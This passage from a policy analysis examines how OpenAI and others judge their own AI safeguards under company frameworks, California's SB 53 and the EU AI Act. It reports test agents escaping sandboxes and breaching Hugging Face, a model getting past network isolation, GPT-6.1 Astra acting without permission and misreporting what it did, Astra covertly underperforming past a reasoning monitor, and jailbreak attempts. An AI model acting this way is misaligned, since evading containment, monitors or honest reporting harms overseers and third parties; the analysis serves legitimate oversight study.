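"Minimize" on its own would be a strict word, close to the British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. "Sufficiently" removes most of that strictness, because it lets OpenAI stop at some level above the minimum, which the framework doesn't specify. In the earlier invented example, better filters reduced the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI's leadership could find either figure sufficient without departing from the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the wording that April, promised "stronger requirements" for what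 sufficient minimisation means in practice. The update strengthened the procedure by adding reports and examples of tests, but it did not put a limit on the risk.

The Safety Advisory Group has to be "confident" before it recommends release, but the framework does not state a level of confidence either. The word might mean 95% sure that a filter misses fewer than 1% of attempts, or just that no member has a serious objection. The scores for individual safeguards could make this test more definite, but staff choose them for each deployment and the company does not commit to publishing them.

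A developer can write a more precise standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, includes a safeguard test for models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. Before release, the company has to verify that red-teamers cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across all types of request, in thousands of hours of testing. An outsider with the test records could check whether the company had done this. However, METR wrote in a later version that it did not believe the example framework reduced risks to acceptable levels.

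OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

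These are real restrictions, but they leave a lot to OpenAI's estimates. Suppose two companies' models each attract 1,000 serious attempts a year, and each success again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The competitor's filter stops 90% of attempts and OpenAI's stops 99%, so 110 get through and the combined yearly risk is about 10%. If OpenAI relaxed its filter to 95%, it would still be more protective than the competitor, but 150 attempts would get through and the combined risk would rise to about 14%. That looks like a meaningful increase, but OpenAI could reach a different answer by assuming that attackers all use whichever model is easiest to misuse. They would then ignore OpenAI's model whether its filter stopped 99% or 95% of attempts, and relaxing it would add no risk. The decision would depend on OpenAI's guess about attackers' behaviour, and OpenAI would save money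 by guessing that they all choose the easiest model.

The framework also allows a similar result less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges any set of safeguards, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The special conditions on adjusting requirements do not apply to this ordinary assessment. If the group thought dangerous help was already widely available, it could find modest safeguards sufficient without formally changing the standard, and the public might learn of this only from OpenAI's published reasoning for the release.

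OpenAI can change the rules themselves by the same process. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a designated person decides whether to adopt them. Anthropic made a major change to its equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Version 3 removed the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Without such a pledge, a company that finds its safeguards inadequate must then decide whether that is a reason to stop.

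### The case for letting developers judge

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. Its staff can test versions that don't refuse requests, compare the model at different stages of training, read the monitoring logs and see exactly how the filters work. An outsider would need much of this access to judge the safeguards, but giving it to many people would create a security risk.

Developers can also act quickly. ITHome reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has built a "control room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. A regulator that had to gather evidence and hear the company's side could not act that quickly.

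Both arguments are strong reasons to have developers run the tests and operate the safeguards, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision is a value judgement, and access to the model gives an engineer no special authority to make it. Speed matters most for an emergency stop, and a company could keep the power to stop its own models even if someone else had to approve a release.

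The company that makes the judgement also earns money from a release and loses ground to competitors if it delays. This can influence the outcome even when staff are honest. If the test is open to interpretation, they can resolve each doubtful point in favour of release and sincerely believe each answer. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may well have been right, since an automated test can be faster without being worse, but the public had no independent measurement to check his claim against.

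California went much further in its criticism when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one party's claim, and there is also evidence against it, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training at some commercial cost.

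OpenAI has called for common rules so that competition doesn't push developers into taking excessive risks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under its proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and companies would not suffer commercially for being cautious. OpenAI also wants international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. These proposals seem inconsistent with the view that each developer's own judgement is enough.

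### How independent are the checks?

The Safety Advisory Group gives safety staff a formal role. OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, so a chief executive who overrules the group would leave a record that the board could later examine. But the group is not independent of the chief executive, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A member who repeatedly recommends delay could lose the seat, and leadership would not have to give a reason.

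The Safety and Security Committee is better placed, since it belongs to the board and its powers don't depend on the chief executive's consent. In 2026, OpenAI described it as a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its weakness is that it gets its reports from the leadership whose decisions it oversees, and the 2025 framework does not give it its own testers or require it to examine each release. Board members who receive a well-written Safeguards Report may not be able to tell which unfavourable results it plays down.

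In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements gave them access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models and training data. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

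The terms protect Apollo's independence in some respects. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

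The assessors still have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said that interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

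The projects are just as limited in what they cover. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest to assessing whether safeguards are adequate. Its first assessment, which lasts six weeks, examines the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and includes access to safety case documents. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also see how test results inform model release decisions.

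## How did developers judge their safeguards when models crossed thresholds in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI's models reached cybersecurity thresholds that none of its earlier models had reached, and each time the company had to decide whether its safeguards were enough. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Its updated framework allowed it to release a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

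### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" requirement

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. As a precaution, OpenAI gave the model safety training, monitored its use automatically, limited advanced functions to trusted users and used threat intelligence to enforce its rules.

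Those safeguards mostly address people who misuse a model. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. SB 53 had taken effect in January, so a company that broke its own framework could be breaking the law.

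OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company said the extra safeguards are required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

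OpenAI's defence holds only if both its reading of the framework and its finding on autonomy are right. Outsiders could assess that reading because the documents were public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

The finding on autonomy was much harder to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Leading a benchmark only shows that other models did worse, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy the framework meant, but it does make OpenAI's confidence look less secure. OpenAI assumed the worst and applied the High safeguards when it couldn't prove that the model could automate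 attacks, yet it accepted the favourable result on autonomy and left the extra safeguards out, even though it couldn't measure autonomy properly.

California's Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In a lawsuit over this release, the good-faith exception in SB 53 might not help OpenAI much, because it applies to false statements and not to the separate duty to comply with a framework. The court would have to decide what the framework required. It might also have to decide whether a note in a safety report clarified that requirement or changed it, since a developer must publish and justify a material change.

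Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. If the complaint is right, OpenAI could have avoided the violation as the invented developer B did, by amending its framework before the launch.

### Containment failed at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox, the restricted computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. After later tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Evaluators often switch such safeguards off, so tests like this one depend heavily on containment. A developer with good safeguards on its public products can therefore still run a dangerous experiment.

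OpenAI responded by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and attacked its research environments.

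The expanded monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. Automated investigators then examine anything suspicious. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

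To test the new system, OpenAI replayed recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left plenty of time to intervene, provided somebody acted on the alert. But a replay is a fairly easy test, because the developer already knows what the attack looked like.

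On 20 September, the research model that escaped its network isolation reached a public chatbot. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. The monitoring worked in this live case, but containment failed again and the response was slow. OpenAI has since written that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

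### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI was already developing Astra, which it says played no part in the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

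OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Acting on a suspicion was sensible, since a developer that waits for proof may spend weeks running a dangerous model under weak controls.

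Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

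OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into one version after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security lab, found somewhat less capability than OpenAI did in its own tests. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both routes to the Critical threshold require success against hardened systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited this result. OpenAI gave more weight to its own browser and operating-system tests and accepted the stricter classification on 1 September.

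### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI planned for malicious users and for harmful actions that Astra might take without being asked. Its scenarios for catastrophic misuse included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI also considered users who split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several accounts.

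To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests and ran several filters as a backup. One type monitors patterns inside the model as it writes. If they suggest harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has determined whether the content is harmful. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

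To deal with unauthorised actions, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to the public product. The monitor reads Astra's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working), and can pause or end a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the monitor may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

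OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions and planned wider access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide what to repair first, but attackers could use them too. Daybreak Blue's safety therefore depends a good deal on whom OpenAI approves and whether anyone steals an approved account. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

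### What the tests of the safeguards showed

The table gives some of the results that OpenAI published with the release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests written to get past the model's training | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems during a very hard hacking task | 56% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Refused harmful biology requests, with safeguards on | 66.2% | 82.9% | SecureBio |
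| Allowed harmless biology requests, with safeguards on | 99% | 95.3% | SecureBio |
| Monitor caught deliberate wrong answers when it read only the model's reasoning and the model had orders to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% | OpenAI |

The 91.5% refusal rate is for the model without its filters, and the prompts came from AI attackers instructed to get past GPT models. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once. If the filters stopped a hypothetical 99% of what the model let through, the chance of getting past both would be below 1%. In practice, the model and its filters may fail together, because an attacker can look for a prompt that defeats all of them.

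OpenAI also tested the layers together. Four private organisations tried to find jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden tasks without making the model much less capable, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company then worked to block them. Some of its own testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which may explain why the internal searches succeeded. OpenAI did not publish how many attempts the four organisations made, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from their results.

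The second row comes from a honeypot, a tempting target that OpenAI planted to see whether the model would cheat as the agents had in July. Astra's clean record is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's. But OpenAI built this test with the July incident in mind, and on 9 September, six days after the release, it added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

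The last row is the most troubling. OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. Astra usually succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

A model that can hide its abilities could lead a developer to believe that it had not crossed a capability threshold. This matters less for Astra's cyber rating, since OpenAI had already put it at the highest level. It matters more in biology, where OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical, partly because it fell short on all four tests for Critical. OpenAI has not reported that Astra hid anything in those tests, and the success in the table came only after explicit orders to evade detection.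 When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that could see everything the model did caught every successful attack. The monitor on the public product also reads both reasoning and actions, but it runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

### Who declared Astra's safeguards sufficient?

On 1 September, two days before it published these results, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI published a summary of that report on 3 September, the day the rollout began. It left out some details that could help attackers and gave no figure for the remaining chance of severe harm.

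The outside testers provided evidence but did not decide whether the safeguards were adequate. Irregular measured what Astra could do, SecureBio measured both biological capability and how often the safeguarded model refused, and the four private organisations looked for jailbreaks. A reader could argue for a delay because the safeguarded model failed to refuse about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI could answer that some of those responses carried little risk, as SecureBio had noted about GPT-5.6 Sol, and that an attacker would need repeated help over many steps. Settling the argument would require examining the responses and deciding how much risk to accept.

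By September, OpenAI had done much more than it did for the GPT-5.3-Codex release. It delayed parts of Astra's development, paid for monitoring that it knew would annoy customers, and published results that count against its own product. These are good reasons to take its judgement seriously, but outsiders can't confirm that judgement because OpenAI never said what result would have meant the safeguards were insufficient.

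### GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating its actions, according to Mint.

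Jain described a trade-off behind the decision. Developers want a model to persist when a task gets difficult, but a more persistent model may also push past limits it should respect. Customers would probably have welcomed the persistence, and many might never have noticed that the model was acting without permission. OpenAI gave up a planned launch over behaviour it had seen mainly in its own tests.

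Self-certification worked well in this case. An outside authority that checked only capability thresholds might not have objected, because the reported problem was how the model used its abilities, not a new level of ability. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its reputation, since the news came eight days after another of its models had escaped network isolation, and a second public failure would have been damaging. That motive still protects the public, as long as the company expects a bad release to embarrass it.

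OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra using the same discretion it had used in February to read its own framework narrowly. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so the law did not require OpenAI to publish the tests that Astra had failed.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after news that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider would need to know what standard OpenAI had set in September to judge whether the newer model had improved enough or the standard had changed.

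## Can the European Commission reject a provider's judgement?

EU law requires AI companies to reduce risk as well as describe how they handle it. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning companies that develop such models and offer them on the EU market. Providers must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from developing, marketing or using these models. They must also test the models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

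Systemic risks are large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

A developer that meets California's SB 53 with a weak but honestly described safeguard could still breach Article 55 of the EU AI Act by leaving a systemic risk unmitigated. But Article 55 does not specify how much the developer must reduce the risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts, describes one way to comply.

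The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that relies on neither the Code nor a harmonised standard (which would give it a presumption of conformity) must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### The provider sets the limit

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a provider writes risk acceptance criteria into its framework. For each main type of systemic risk, it defines tiers that work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can do now. The provider explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies why this method ensures that risks are acceptable. It also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier.

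The provider has to finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, so it cannot invent the criteria after release. But it may already have most of its test results when it finalises the framework. It can also update the framework later, as long as it records what it changed and why.

When the provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and users getting round the safeguards. Suppose a provider accepts a yearly risk of catastrophe of up to 1%. In the earlier invented example, with 1,000 attempts a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per success, a filter that stops 99.5% of attempts leaves a risk of about 0.5%. If the provider allows for three times as many failures as it measured, the risk rises to about 1.5% and it has to improve the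 filter before release. If it allows for one and a half times as many, the risk is about 0.75% and it can release the model.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set its size. It also lets providers use a label such as "moderate" instead of a numerical estimate of risk, so two providers could accept very different risks under the same label.

Measure 4.2 allows a provider to continue developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take the necessary steps, which can include holding back or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This commitment is firmer than any in Anthropic's own policy since the company dropped its pledge to pause. But the provider itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, which is the commitment's weak point.

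### "Appropriate" safeguards and the Model Report

Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safeguards, including ones that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples include filters, training a model to refuse requests, and giving access to approved users first. Whether a safeguard is appropriate depends partly on how the provider releases the model, such as whether users can download the weights.

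The word "sufficiently" is as open to interpretation here as it is in OpenAI's framework. The Code gives officials a slightly firmer basis for challenging a provider's judgement, because its introduction says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. If a provider's filter let through ten times as many attacks as its competitors' filters, the AI Office could ask why the provider had not adopted a better one.

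Before release, the provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the provider justifies in detail why the risk is acceptable, states the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how it decided to proceed. It also compares the risk with and without safeguards and describes the safeguards' limitations. For each relevant test, the provider includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and officials can ask for more.

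This evidence would have been useful in a case like GPT-6 Astra's, where a monitor that read only the model's reasoning usually missed wrong answers that the model had been told to hide. The Code's examples of what a provider should report include reasoning that humans find harder to read. An official with the full report could ask how the safety margin allowed for this problem.

But the report may arrive too late to affect the launch. A provider has to send it by the time the model goes on the market, so officials might receive hundreds of pages on release day. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, but the provider must send an interim version with its justification without delay.

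### When outsiders have to test the model

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the provider's own staff, with two exceptions. A provider can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

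Both exceptions are sensible, because repeating every test for a slightly changed model would waste scarce expertise, and a company can't hire qualified specialists if there are none. The exceptions also leave important judgements to the provider, which decides whether two models are similar enough and whether a candidate is qualified. The provider has to justify in the Model Report any exception it uses, so the AI Office can challenge its decision.

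After release, the provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further research, unless the model again counts as similarly safe or safer. The access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's chain of thought. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

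These evaluators have stronger rights than they would under California's law, but they cannot veto a release. The provider only has to explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision. If an evaluator found a universal jailbreak the day before launch, the provider could judge the remaining risk acceptable, release the model and explain why.

### How European law differs from California's

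| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| Who first sets the acceptable level of risk | Developer | Provider |
| What the regulator receives about a release | Public transparency report | Model Report with the full justification, under the Code |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | No duty to report | Report within five days, under the Code |
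| Power to demand stronger safeguards | None | Yes, after an evaluation raises enough concern |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the Code, developer A from the earlier example would have to explain to the AI Office why a yearly risk of about 10% was acceptable, and the AI Office could reject the explanation.

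### What the Commission can do

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information about its compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding and as a preliminary step before formal proceedings.

If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also investigate systemic risk after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts. It then has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre reports in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

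The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the Commission to request the source code, the weights and every level of model access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and prepare for them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it considers any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

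This is a big change from the spring of 2026, when the Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos but had not yet discussed possible access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and do not include the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission can also request new safeguards if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

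Although the Commission "requests" measures, Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry them out, refuses access to a model or breaches the relevant rules. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which would be much harder to absorb than California's $1 million penalty.

These procedures take time, and the provider can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. These measures require a preliminary finding that the provider has breached the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can therefore block a dangerous release if it learns enough beforehand to make that finding.

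### What "serious and substantiated concern" demands

The Act does not define this phrase, and the Commission has not yet used the power, so its meaning has to come from the text. "Serious" seems to refer to how severe the possible harm is and how likely it is. A small chance of thousands of deaths could qualify, while frequent rude answers from a chatbot would not. "Substantiated" means officials need evidence, such as test results showing that novices can get past the filters and obtain working instructions.

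That evidence has to come from an evaluation under Article 92. Newspaper reports about a jailbreak could prompt an evaluation but not replace one. The concern must also involve systemic risk at EU level, so a flaw that affected only a few customers would probably not be enough.

"Concern" is a lower standard than proof that a catastrophe will happen, or even that one is likely. It has to be, because nobody can prove in advance how often attackers will try or succeed. The wording also doesn't require the Commission to find that the provider broke its own framework, so the Commission could still request stronger safeguards from a provider that kept every promise in a lax framework.

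The text explicitly requires an evaluation before a request for new safeguards but not before a request for a recall, even though a recall is usually more drastic. All three types of request must be "necessary and appropriate", and a court might expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for new safeguards. The Commission would take a considerable legal risk by recalling a major model without evaluating it first.

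### Could the Commission substitute its own judgement?

The Commission could most easily reject a provider's judgement if the provider had missed its own target, because the Commission would not have to question the provider's criteria. Suppose the provider accepts a yearly risk of up to 1% and claims that its filter stops 99.5% of attempts, but the Commission's experts find that it stops only 95%. Fifty attempts would then get through, and the yearly risk would be about 5%.

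Developer A is a harder case because the Commission might agree with all its measurements and still consider a 10% risk of catastrophe outrageous. The Commission could argue that A had not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires, and that A's criteria did not ensure an acceptable outcome. A could reply that the Commission had published a Code that let providers choose their criteria, and that no law set a limit below 10%. The Commission would probably win at 10%, since A would struggle to justify such a high risk to any court.

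At a risk of 0.1%, the outcome is much less predictable. This matches the standard for the Thames Barrier but is far above Switzerland's limits for accidents with many deaths. If the Commission demanded a safer model, the provider could fairly ask where the Commission's limit came from and whether competitors had to meet it too. The Commission can substitute its own judgement in an individual case, but without a published limit it would have to defend each decision from first principles.

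Many disputes may end in compromise. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers to add safeguards, and the Commission can make those promises binding. This is faster than a long court case, but a few officials and company lawyers may decide in private how much risk is tolerable, and the public may learn little about their reasons.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Code, which lets a provider release a dangerous model if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Her remark to the press does not bind the AI Office.

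### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests at first, but cash.ch later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

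Both companies had disclosed that their models attacked other organisations during tests that summer. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself.

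In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies' incident reports did not give the Commission the full picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, even an honest Model Report could leave out an important failure.

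KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission received replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not publicly ordered a new safeguard, recalled a model or fined a company under these powers.

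The planned cases may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin mentions argue that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. But Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view because it expressly mentions risks from a model's development.

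If the exemption applies, the Commission could scrutinise OpenAI's public safeguards but might have no power over its test containment. By OpenAI's account, the attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in that containment, not in the public safeguards.

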